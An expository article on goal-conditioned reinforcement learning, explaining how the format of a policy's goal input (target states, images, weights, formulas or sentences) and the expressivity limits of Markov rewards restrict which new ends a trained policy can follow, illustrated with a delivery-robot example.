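# How the Format of a Goal Input Limits Which New Ends a Policy Can Follow

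## A policy that takes its end as an input

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, has only a few parts. At each step the program finds itself in a *state*, a description of the current situation, such as a robot's position or the stones on a game board. It takes an *action*, the environment moves on to a next state (sometimes partly by chance), and a reward function gives that step a number, the *reward*. The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from now on is

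$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s, and today it is nearly always a neural network. Training adjusts the network to increase its return.

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function specifies the end, and the policy doesn't receive it as an input. A network that has learned to win a board game has no input through which a user could ask it to play for a draw. A *goal-conditioned policy*, written π(a | s, z), chooses its action from the current state s and a goal input z, so a user can ask for something else after training by changing z and leaving the network alone. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea of one agent for many goals to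 1993. The universal value functions of 2015 put it into a single neural network. A goal input can be a position, a picture of the finished scene, a number, a list of weights, a formula or a sentence. Its format limits which ends a user can ask for, whatever the policy has learned.

### From a slow planner to a fast policy

Many policies are trained to imitate a slower planner, or search procedure. At every decision, the planner tries out many sequences of actions in a simulation or a learned model, scores where they lead, and takes the best first action. Distillation runs the planner in many situations, records its choices, and trains a network to predict the choice directly from the situation.

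Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a network to copy a planner's moves in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board with a chain of stones. The planner, Monte Carlo tree search, ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. The network trained on 100,000 of the planner's decisions, then on three more batches of 100,000 from positions that the network's own play had produced. Without any search, the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the planner. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, applied the same approach to a language model, training it on text made from search records of board games. The model answers without search, and its win rate on games held out of training rose from 15% to 45%.

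The Hex search scored its simulated games by who won. The network trained to copy it received only positions and moves, so the end of winning is now implicit in its weights. Somebody who wanted a different end, such as a long and instructive game against a beginner, could change the search's scoring rule and immediately get different moves. They would have to retrain the network on a new set of recorded moves.

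*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test psychologists use for this difference. A rat learns where the water is in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old place, that is evidence that a goal was guiding it; if it keeps running there, the behaviour was a habit. By this test the search is goal-directed and its distilled copy is a habit, though a very effective one.

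Distillation can also keep the end as an input. He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, built a planner that makes a robot hand turn a cube to a requested orientation. One network, which had learned from a person's aimless play with the cube, proposes 1,024 short motions. A learned model predicts where each would leave the cube, and the robot starts on the motion whose predicted outcome comes closest to the request. The goal enters only in this last comparison. To distill the planner, He and colleagues took 54,000 recorded states, paired each with 24 target orientations and stored what the planner chose for every pair, about 1.3 million examples in all. They then trained a network by minimising

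$$-\log \pi_\theta(\hat a^{*} \mid h, o_g),$$

where $\hat a^{*}$ is the planner's choice, $h$ the recent history and $o_g$ the target. The simplest loss for Hex was $-\log \pi(a^{*} \mid s)$. The only real difference is one more symbol behind the bar, and the data that go with it: because each state came with 24 goals, and different goals often call for different motions, a network that ignored $o_g$ would have predicted badly.

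The copy takes 21.8 milliseconds per decision against about 134 for the planner, so it is roughly six times as fast (He and colleagues write seven). It is also less precise. On 128 simulated trials, it came within 0.6 radians of the target, about 34 degrees, in 72.7% of cases against the planner's 91.4%, and within 0.4 radians in 40.6% against 72.7%. Some of that success does not come from following the goal, since the play network, which receives no goal, passes within 0.6 radians of the target 36.7% of the time. The figures are provisional because the preprint still lists some results as missing.

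The policy that copies the planner also loses flexibility, which success rates don't measure. It accepts only a target orientation, while the planner could in principle use any scoring rule that can be computed from predicted outcomes, including one that penalises spinning the cube too fast.

### What gives a goal input its meaning

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The first member is the goal input, a compact code for the goal. The second is a goal-achievement function, which scores how well a state or a step serves it. For a target position the function can be as simple as

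$$R(s \mid z) = 1 \text{ if } D(\varphi(s), z) < \varepsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $\varphi$ picks the position out of the state, $D$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. If z is instead a list of weights $(\beta_1, \dots, \beta_N)$ over several objectives, the function is the weighted sum $\sum_i \beta_i R^i(s)$. Colas and colleagues also describe goals that are the index of one item on a fixed menu, and goals that are conditions a state either meets or fails, which may take the form of a sentence.

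The pair matters because z has no meaning on its own. For example, (0.3, 0.7) is a spot on the floor under a distance function, but under a weighted sum it might mean that speed counts for 30% and quiet for 70%. The function used in training determines which meaning the policy acts on.

Goals given in words are no safer. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that receives camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three VLAs on picking one of two objects, after training that paired the word "red" with a downward reach. In the test, the red object was on top. One model, GR00T-N1.6, had learned to treat "red" as "down". It reached for the correct object in only 5% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, though it was correct every time the instruction named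 a position. Another model, Being-H0.5, scored 95% on "red" and 45% on "blue", most likely because it tended to take the upper object whatever the word was.

### A delivery robot and six changes of end

A small example will help compare the formats. A robot delivers parcels to an office that it can reach by three routes, each with a score for speed and a score for quiet.

| Route | Speed | Quiet |
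|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0 |
| Long way | 0 | 10 |
| Back passage | 4 | 4 |

The corridor has a carpet and the other two routes don't. All three end at the same door. After training, the robot's users may come back with any of six requests:

- A new destination: take the parcel to the mail room.
- A path constraint, a condition on how the robot gets there: stay off the carpet.
- A new trade-off between things the robot already has scores for: tonight, quiet matters more than speed.
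- A new objective, which nobody scored during training: use as little battery as possible.
- An order of events: get a signature at reception before going to the office.
- A threshold or an attitude to risk: take a route that scores at least 3 on both counts, or the one least likely to be late, even if it is slower on average.

Some ordinary goals can only be judged from a sequence of states, such as "jump twice", and others combine something to maximise with a limit, such as walking fast while keeping power consumption under a cap. Colas and colleagues list both kinds among the open problems of their field. *Language2Drive* (2026) lists target identity, numerical bounds, prohibitions and temporal conditions among the things a driving instruction may include.

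### Three questions about a request

When the robot doesn't do what a user asked, the cause may be the format of the goal input, the training data, or how the policy uses the input. Distinguishing these causes is useful because they have different remedies.

An end is *expressible* if some value of the goal input stands for it. If z is a pair of floor coordinates, the mail room is expressible. "Stay off the carpet" isn't, because every pair of coordinates specifies a place to go, not a place to avoid on the way. This follows from the format, so no experiment is needed. There are also formal results on which ends a given kind of reward can express.

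A policy may fail to follow a goal that its input format can express if training did not cover that goal. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested robots that had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink, by asking them to pack fries and then a drink. The instruction stated this order clearly, and the robots had handled all three items before, but success dropped sharply. The robots tended to reach for the burger first, as they had in every training sequence.

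Training does not always make a policy depend on its goal input. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials over 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 92.3% without instructions and 96.2% with them. *Language2Drive* explains that this can happen when every scene in the data comes with a single expert trajectory, because a policy can then imitate the expert by recognising the scene, without using the words. *PlayPolicy* prevents this by having 24 goals for each state.

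*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier experiments that fit that account. In the part of LIBERO where ten tasks share one kitchen, a policy given the instruction for a different task in the same scene completed that task in 97% of episodes. In another part of LIBERO, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials after the experimenters changed the object's name in the instruction. The two experiments used different policies as well as different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison, and *Language2Drive* itself calls for controlled training runs to settle the matter.

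### The trained default

A goal input never specifies everything. Training settles whatever the input leaves open, and the result is the *trained default*. Suppose the delivery robot's goal input is a destination, and that it earned a reward of 1 on arrival during training, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the corridor takes 50 steps, the reward is worth about 0.61 at the start. If the long way takes 100, it is worth about 0.37. The discount therefore trains the robot to prefer the corridor without any explicit instruction, and the destination input can't change that preference because it is stored in the weights.

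Jang and colleagues tested what policies do by default when the input specifies no goal. They gave six VLA checkpoints an empty instruction in the shared kitchen, from 200 starting positions each. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The checkpoints' training data contained no examples of a robot staying still. Putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six, even though the input could express the request in plain words. Further training, in which some inputs named no task and the correct response was to hold still, did change the default. The retrained policies completed no tasks on such inputs, but only one of three training runs kept the arm reliably in place, and the robots still started moving when the instruction asked for something impossible.

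The same may be true of how a task is done. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a robot that received a correction on how to act succeeded less often than one that tried again without a correction, and a correction did not clearly work better than the opposite correction. The paper suggests that language may work mainly as a label for the task. If so, the instruction selects the task, and the policy's default behavior determines how the robot does it.

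This is why a change that the format can't express is more troublesome than an ordinary failure. A user who wants the robot off the carpet, but can send only a destination, sends "office" again. The robot's end hasn't changed, so it takes the carpeted corridor and arrives. There is no error, and a log that counts deliveries records a success. Retraining the robot to avoid carpets would help that user, but it would only replace one default with another. The next user might be in a hurry and want the corridor, but could still send only a destination.

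## How to compare what goal formats can say

A user who can send the delivery robot only a destination clearly can't ask it to stay off the carpet. It is harder to compare a pair of weights for speed and quiet with a logical formula. The formula looks more flexible, but it isn't obvious whether it can express every goal the weights can. To compare them, we need a common account of what a goal input means.

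### A goal as a ranking of policies

Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics the distinction between the form of an expression (its syntax) and its meaning (its semantics). The goals "eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but favour much the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the reward numbers are the form. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward in a task changes the numbers without changing how the policies rank. Abel and Ho therefore treat the meaning of a goal as a preference among policies. The full preference is a *policy ordering*, which ranks all policies from better to worse and allows ties.

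Each value of a goal input z stands for an objective, and each objective ranks the policies. A format's reach is the set of rankings its values can produce, and an end is expressible if its ranking is in that set. The comparison uses rankings rather than values because several values may produce the same ranking. For example, the weights (3, 7) and (30, 70) are different inputs with the same meaning.

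The ranking also includes the trained default, such as the delivery robot's preference for the corridor. Without a discount in training, the corridor and the long way would rank equally under the goal "office".

Averaging two values of z doesn't necessarily give a value that represents both goals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows the best path to a big cheese via a small blue one, and the best path via a small pink one. Averaging the two paths may send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, while planning for all three cheeses gives a different route. Similarly, if z is a location's coordinates, averaging those of the office and the mail room gives a third location, possibly inside a wall.

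### Counting policies and goals

Some limits of a goal format follow from counting. In a small world with 10 states and 4 actions, a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, makes one of 4 choices in each state, so there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ such policies. If the goal input is a single target state, it has 10 possible values, so a trained network can produce at most 10 of those policies. Specifying one policy takes 20 bits, but a target state provides only about 3.3, so training has to determine the rest.

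The gap is much larger for rankings. Even if a ranking only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576} - 1$ possible rankings when at least one policy has to be acceptable.

The count shows less than it seems to, because most of the million policies are pointless, such as walking into a wall forever, and nobody will ever request them. Counting also stops working when the goal input is continuous. A single real number can take infinitely many values, so a count can't rule anything out, but a format built on real numbers may still be unable to express a ranking that somebody wants. Checking this requires an argument about how the objective is constructed.

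### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give such an argument with only two states and two actions. For example, suppose a cleaning robot goes back and forth between two rooms. On each visit it can vacuum (action 1) or dust (action 2), and it moves on to the other room either way. Its owner wants one room vacuumed and the other dusted, and doesn't care which is which. If 12 is the policy that vacuums the first room and dusts the second, the owner wants 12 and 21 to rank above 11 and 22, as in the logical operation "exclusive or".

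A Markov reward gives a number for each job in each room. Call it $R_1(a)$ in the first room and $R_2(a)$ in the second. Because the robot's action doesn't affect where it goes, the discounted number of visits to each room is the same for every policy. Call these numbers $d_1$ and $d_2$. The expected returns are then

$$V(12) = d_1 R_1(1) + d_2 R_2(2), \qquad V(21) = d_1 R_1(2) + d_2 R_2(1),$$

$$V(11) = d_1 R_1(1) + d_2 R_2(1), \qquad V(22) = d_1 R_1(2) + d_2 R_2(2).$$

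Each line contains the same four terms, so

$$V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22).$$

If 12 and 21 both scored higher than 11 and 22, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of Markov rewards can produce the ranking, and changing the discount doesn't help, since it only changes $d_1$ and $d_2$. A reward with memory could produce the ranking by giving a point whenever the robot switches jobs, but a Markov reward depends only on the current step.

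The general theorem covers three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a partial ranking of policies, and as a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each of them, at least some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient linear programming procedure that takes a finite environment and a task, and returns a Markov reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists.

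The answer can depend on how strictly one reads the task. Suppose the owner only wants to avoid having both rooms dusted, so 11, 12 and 21 are all acceptable. If these three must score the same, then by the equation above, 22 must too. If they only have to score higher than 22, it is enough to give one point per vacuumed room, counting each room once, so that 11, 12, 21 and 22 score 2, 1, 1 and 0.

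A second example is a robot on a grid that can pick any direction but must always move in that direction. No Markov reward can rank the four acceptable policies above all the others. The proof of the linear-programming procedure helps to explain why. From any policy, one can reach an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without the value ever falling. If the acceptable policies all had higher values than the others, a path starting from an acceptable policy could never leave the acceptable set, so single-state changes would have to link the acceptable policies to one another. But "always left" and "always up" differ in every cell, and all the policies between them are unacceptable.

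### When a Markov reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling and three colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which a Markov reward suffices. Abel and Ho summarise the result as resting on two assumptions. The first is that one policy is better than another if, from some point in time onwards, its outcomes are always preferred. The second is that a reward expresses a preference if the values computed from it rank outcomes in the preferred order. Under these assumptions, a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

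Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk:

- any two prospects can be compared;
- the comparisons are transitive, so there are no circles;
- preferences are continuous, so that if one prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second and some other mixture is worse;
- preferences are independent of common elements, so mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result.

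The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires preferences to behave as they do in a discounted sum when the same step is put in front of two futures A and B. The futures' values become $r + \gamma V(A)$ and $r + \gamma V(B)$, so their order stays the same and the gap between them shrinks by a factor of γ. In the general result the discount may vary from step to step, whereas standard reinforcement learning keeps it fixed.

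The cleaning task violates the fifth axiom because the owner's preference about the second room depends on what was done in the first. The owner wants the second room dusted if the first was vacuumed, and vacuumed if the first was dusted. The task does satisfy the first four axioms, because the owner's preferences can be represented by an expected score, where a whole run scores 1 if the two rooms get different jobs and 0 otherwise.

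### Seventeen ways to write an objective

There are many alternatives to Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams, et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or general ways of writing down objectives. In the paper's sense, one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. A single counterexample shows that it can't. The paper settles the question for all 289 ordered pairs (17 × 17, including each formalism with itself).

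There is no single scale from weak to strong. Each of the following five formalisms can express rankings that the other four can't.

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | One of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a formula about the whole run, such as "never enter state 6", comes out true | Can't put three deterministic policies in strict order if the environment involves no chance |
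| Limit average reward | The average reward per step over an endless run | Ignores differences that last only a finite time |
| Reward machine | The expected return, where a small memory switches between several reward functions | A tiny change in the policy can only change the score by a tiny amount |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of the expected return | Policies with the same expected return always tie |
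| Regularised reinforcement learning | The expected return, adjusted by a term for how the policy spreads its probability over actions | Fails on the cleaning task, by the same equation |

The reward machine's limit is easiest to see by comparison with temporal logic. Suppose a robot that runs forever slips onto the carpet with probability p at each step. Under the temporal logic rule "never touch the carpet", its score is 1 if p is exactly 0. If p is even slightly above 0, the robot will eventually touch the carpet, so its score is 0. A reward machine that subtracts one point per slip, with discount factor γ, gives an expected total penalty of p/(1 − γ), which falls smoothly to 0 as p does. A user may want either the temporal logic rule, which gives every imperfect robot the same score, or the reward machine, which ranks them by how rarely they slip.

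An outer function can make it possible to express the cleaning task. If each dusted room earns one point, the four policies score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a function that is highest at 1 then ranks the two policies that dust one room above the others.

The most expressive formalisms are also the least practical, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is tractable to optimise in general. One of them scores a policy by an arbitrary function of several expected returns. To reach its full expressiveness, it needs a separate reward function for every possible transition, or 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 in the small world with 10 states and 4 actions. Another result depends on encoding a whole trajectory in the digits of one real number and decoding it again, which needs more precision than any computer has.

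The comparison also covers only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. Subramani and colleagues chose this restriction because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce stationary policies. Their negative results carry over to policies with memory, because a formalism that can't express a ranking of stationary policies still can't when there are more policies to rank. Some positive results don't carry over. For example, ranking stationary policies by how often they make each transition covers everything a reward machine can express, but this isn't true for policies with memory, because two of them may make the same transitions equally often in a different order. Goal-conditioned policies often have some memory, as the distilled network for turning a cube did, so the diagram of which formalism covers which is only a partial guide to them.

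### Thresholds, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of request that people make. The first combines several scores by a rule. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the rule's ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. A Markov reward therefore can't express giving one score strict priority over another, maximising the worst score, counting how many scores reach a threshold, or maximising one score while keeping another above a floor, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. The delivery robot's "at least 3 on both counts" is a threshold rule. It favours the back passage, which a weighted sum of speed and quiet never puts first.

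The second kind is caution. A policy that reliably earns 5 has a lower expected return than one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing (5 against 5.5), but many people would prefer it. Economists usually represent this preference by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. The safe policy then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that no second Markov reward can build in this caution if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is, because any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way have returns that differ only by a shift and a change of scale. A cautious agent's willingness to gamble depends on how much it has already won, which can't be determined from the current step. There can be exceptions when each state can be reached by only one path, because the state then determines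 the history.

The third kind concerns what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer can list all the places in one building that have no way back and penalize them, but the list will be wrong for the next building. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce such an instruction in any one environment, but no single reward can do so in all of them unless the instruction didn't depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward expressing it in all of them. This matters for goal inputs because the same value of z is supposed to keep its meaning when the robot moves to a new place.

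All these results treat a task as a ranking. If a task were only one desired policy, stationary and deterministic, a Markov reward could always express it by giving 1 for that policy's action in each state and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate consider this standard too weak because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Anyone who could write that reward would also already know what to do in every state and would hardly need to train anything.

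### Are the tasks contrived or irrational?

Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks, such as dusting exactly one of two rooms, are rare. They generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and ran their procedure on each set. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to one example. But people don't choose tasks at random, so these results are weak evidence about what people want. The thresholds and cautious preferences in Skalse and Abate are better evidence on that.

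A more serious objection, which Subramani and colleagues raise against their own results, is that the inexpressible preferences are irrational, so nothing is lost by being unable to express them. Suppose only finitely many trajectories are possible and we judge policies by the probability they give each one. Then any ranking of policies that can't be produced by scoring whole trajectories and comparing expected scores must violate continuity or independence.

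For example, a customer might care only whether a parcel arrives at least half the time. Services that deliver 90% and 100% of the time are then equally good. If a coin flip cancels each delivery on tails, the rates drop to 45% and 50%, and the customer strictly prefers the second service. This violates independence, because adding the same chance of cancellation to both services should not break the tie.

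But this objection supports scoring whole trajectories, and such scores can express far more than Markov rewards can. The cleaning task and the square-root version of caution both come from trajectory scores, so they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but no Markov reward expresses them. Only some of the inexpressible tasks, such as the customer's threshold, violate the axioms, and the axioms themselves are open to dispute. Abel and Ho cite a 1962 paper by the economist Robert Aumann that argues against one of them, and the philosopher Ruth Chang's case that some experiences can't be compared. Whether preferences are coherent also matters less for a policy that takes instructions. A robot that can't accept the service level a customer has asked for fails the customer whether or not the request is part of a coherent set of preferences.

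### From a formalism to a goal format

A formalism covers every objective a designer could write down before training. A goal format usually covers far fewer, because training fixes a family of objectives and z only selects one of them. In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, a Markov reward for each state and action can be any table of 40 numbers. A policy trained to reach single target states has learned to optimize only 10 of these tables. "Stay out of state 6" is another table that is just as easy to write, but no value of z represents it.

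The delivery robot's requests show how large the difference is. The table assumes that the state records only the robot's position, except where noted.

| Request | Can a Markov reward express it? | Can a destination input? |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the mail room | Yes | Yes |
| Stay off the carpet | Yes, with a penalty for each step on it | No |
| Put quiet before speed tonight | Yes, with a weighted sum | No |
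| Use little battery | Yes, if position and action determine the power used | No |
| Get a signature at reception first | Only if the state also records the signature | No |
| Be as unlikely as possible to arrive late | Only if the state also includes the time | No |
| Score at least 3 on both speed and quiet | Not as a ranking of all policies | No |

For most of these requests, then, the obstacle is the destination format, not the theory of Markov rewards. A designer can make the carpet request possible by training on a wider family of rewards with the same algorithm. The signature and deadline requests require a richer state. The threshold request requires an algorithm built for a different kind of objective, and Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for several of the cases they study.

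A goal format can also express goals that the training formalism cannot. For example, a user can type "score at least 3 on both counts" into a policy that accepts sentences. If training assigned a Markov reward to every sentence, the policy will have learned to pursue some Markov reward for this one too, and its ranking of the routes will differ somewhere from the user's.

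## Target states and target images

So far the delivery robot's goal input has been a spot on the floor. But a goal input can describe any end state, for example with the position of a box, the angle of every joint in a robot arm, or a photograph of a laid table. These inputs describe the end state but not how to reach it.

### How a policy learns to reach any state

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) gave a reward of 1 for the step that enters the target state g and 0 for every other step, and ended the episode on arrival. The value V(s, g) is the discounted reward a robot can expect if it starts in state s and heads for g. Schaul and colleagues trained one network, a *universal value function*, to estimate V(s, g) for every pair of state and goal, whereas earlier systems learned a separate value function for each goal.

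Because nearby goals have similar values, the network can estimate values for goals it never trained on. In a small grid world with deadly lava squares, Schaul and colleagues trained on half of the possible target states and got useful behaviour on the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained only on goals in three of them, and the network could still direct an agent to goals in the fourth. The fourth room's squares had already appeared in training as states, and the network processed states and goals partly with the same layers. This format therefore handles new destinations like the mail room well.

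A reward that arrives only at the target is hard to learn from, because an untrained policy almost never gets there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the target is a random pattern. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion patterns, so a learner will practically never hit the right one. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits.

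Their remedy, hindsight relabelling, let DQN succeed with up to 50 bits. After each episode, they stored every step twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal replaced by the state in which the episode ended. The recorded actions reached that state, so the relabelled copy contains a success. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy takes, but not what those actions do. It requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal. Training needs no human labels, only a function that returns, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. If goals are full states, the function can return the state itself.

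Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. The arm learned none of the three tasks without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it. It did best when each step was paired with four or eight states from later in the same episode. On a physical arm, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials at first, and in all 5 after they retrained it with noise in the box's position.

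Relabelling also limits what z can mean. Each recorded run gets a label that describes a state it reached. If one run crosses the carpet and another goes round it, but both end at the same door, they get the same label.

### The six requests, with a target state as input

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, state exactly what the discounted reward measures. If reaching the goal earns 1, the best achievable value is

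$$V^*(s, g) = \gamma^{d^*(s, g)},$$

where $d^*$ is the *temporal distance*. When no chance is involved, this is the number of steps on the shortest path from s to g. This is why the delivery robot prefers the corridor by default. Many systems instead subtract 1 for each step until arrival. In the earlier example, the corridor then scores −39.5 and the long way −63.4, which keeps them in the same order. So does any other discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

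All three routes end in the same state and share one goal input, so there is still no value of z that represents the requests about the carpet, quiet and the threshold.

The input also gives the user no control over risk, because the discount fixes how much risk the robot accepts. Suppose the corridor now takes 30 steps when it's clear and 130 when it's crowded, each half of the time, while the back passage always takes 70. The corridor is slower on average, at 80 steps, but its expected value is (0.740 + 0.271)/2 ≈ 0.505, against 0.495 for the back passage, so the robot takes the corridor. Under a discount, each extra step of delay lowers the value by less than the one before, so very late arrivals are penalized only a little more than late ones. A user who has to be on time can't use the input to tell the robot so.

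Some of these limits disappear if the state records more than the robot's position.

| Request | What the state would have to record | The target a user could then set |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off the carpet | Whether the wheels have touched the carpet on this trip | At the office, carpet untouched |
| Get a signature first | Whether the form has a signature | At the office, form signed |
| Use little battery | The charge left | At the office, exactly 80% left |
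| Put quiet before speed | The noise made so far | At the office, with exactly this much noise |
| Score at least 3 on both counts | Both running scores | At the office, with scores of exactly 4 and 4 |

This works well for the carpet and the signature, which are yes-or-no facts, but badly for amounts, because the user has to name a figure. If the best route leaves 85% of the charge and the user asks for 90%, every policy earns a reward of 0. If the user asks for 60%, the robot has to waste energy to match that figure.

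Another drawback of the extra records is that somebody who only wants the parcel at the office must also specify a battery level, an amount of noise and the state of the carpet record.

### Over-specification

A goal image shows more than the goal itself. A photograph of a red mug on a tray also shows which red mug it is, where every other object stands, where the robot's arm is and how the light falls. If the reward requires an exact match, one moved chair can make the goal unreachable. A reward based on distance to the goal is more forgiving, but Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020) point out in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* that distances between raw images have little to do with distances in the world. They also note that a reward computed from the whole scene pushes the policy to move all the objects into place at once.

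Some simple requests cannot be expressed as a single image. A user who would accept any red object has to choose one and photograph it in place. If a red mug is 5 steps away and the photograph shows a red bowl 40 steps away, the robot makes the longer trip. A user who wants a parcel moved anywhere but its current spot has a similar problem, because a photograph of the finished scene always shows the parcel in one particular place.

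### Goals that leave something open

One remedy is to define the goal over only some of the state variables. Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal as a yes-or-no test on a state, such as "the x coordinate equals 3", which leaves y free. In their robot tasks the goal is the position of the box or puck, within a tolerance, so the arm can end up anywhere. But the designer chooses these variables before training. A user who later wants the box upright can't ask for that, because the goal doesn't include orientation.

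A mask leaves the choice to the user. The goal input then has two parts, a target g and a list b of zeros and ones, and a state earns the reward if

$$|s_i - g_i| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \text{ with } b_i = 1.$$

The user in a hurry sets the mask b to 1 for position and 0 for battery charge. Relabelling still works without changes, since any state the robot has reached matches its own values under every possible mask. Choosing a mask is difficult for camera images because individual pixels don't correspond to objects such as a mug.

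Zadaianchuk and colleagues address this with a model that learns, without labels, to split a camera image into objects, each with an appearance and a position. In training, a goal is one object from the first image together with a new position for it. At test time, the system splits the user's goal image into one goal per object, and the policy pursues them one after another, so it no longer has to move everything at once. But every object found in the image still becomes a goal, so the robot will also move the cups that the user didn't care about unless someone deletes those goals.

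A third option is to let z stand for a set of states, any of which satisfies the goal. Schaul and colleagues mention sets of states and continuous regions as possible goals for a universal value function, though each goal in their grid-world experiments was a single state. The 10-state world from the previous section has 1,023 non-empty sets of states, so specifying a set takes about 10 bits, compared with 3.3 for a single state. A set can express the goal "any red object" by including every state in which a red object is on the tray.

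Sets make training harder because relabelling no longer has one obvious answer. Each visited state belongs to 512 of the 1,023 sets, and if training always relabels with the single state reached, the policy never practises choosing among alternatives. A set of final states still can't keep the robot off the carpet, because the robot satisfies "anywhere but the carpet" before it moves. An input that marks regions to avoid along the whole route is a different format, which the next section covers.

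### Learned goal embeddings

Many recent systems replace the goal given to the policy with a *goal embedding*, a list of numbers that a network has learned to compute from the goal, in the hope that the embedding will drop irrelevant detail. Park and colleagues describe a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. They prove that this description contains enough information for an optimal goal-reaching policy and is the same for any two images of the same underlying situation. In practice they train a value function of the form $\psi(s)^\top \varphi(g)$ and use $\varphi(g)$ as the embedding.

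The second property only partly helps with over-specification. The ideal embedding ignores a flicker of light, which changes the image but not the situation. But the situation includes the position of every object, including a cup that the robot could move, and the embedding doesn't capture whether the user cares about the cup. The embedding also doesn't add new ends, since it is computed from a target state and can at most treat two targets as one. And because it describes the goal in terms of travel times, it builds speed into the goal's description.

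*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that an embedding can preserve everything needed to estimate values and still merge goals that require different actions. For example, a robot standing midway between two doors is equally far from both, so a code that only has to give the right distance from that spot could be the same for both doors, although one is on the left and the other on the right. The full description that Park and colleagues define avoids this problem because it includes distances from other places, which differ between the doors. Hyeon and colleagues report that, in systems where one policy sets subgoals for another, embeddings learned by training the lower policy to predict actions consistently did better than embeddings learned from values.

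Park and colleagues tested their embeddings on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which policies learn from fixed recordings. With one standard learning algorithm, average success over 13 tasks was 41% with the embedding and 34% when the policy received the goal state directly. The gain comes entirely from the five robot-arm tasks, where the average rose from 30% to 50%. On the other eight tasks, where a simulated body moves through a maze or dribbles a ball, the average was 36% with the embedding and 37% without. With camera images, the embedding reduced success on two puzzle tasks from 22% and 65% to zero. Park and colleagues attribute this drop to the embedding compressing the goal before the policy can compare it with the current view. A policy that receives the raw goal image can compare the two from its first layer.

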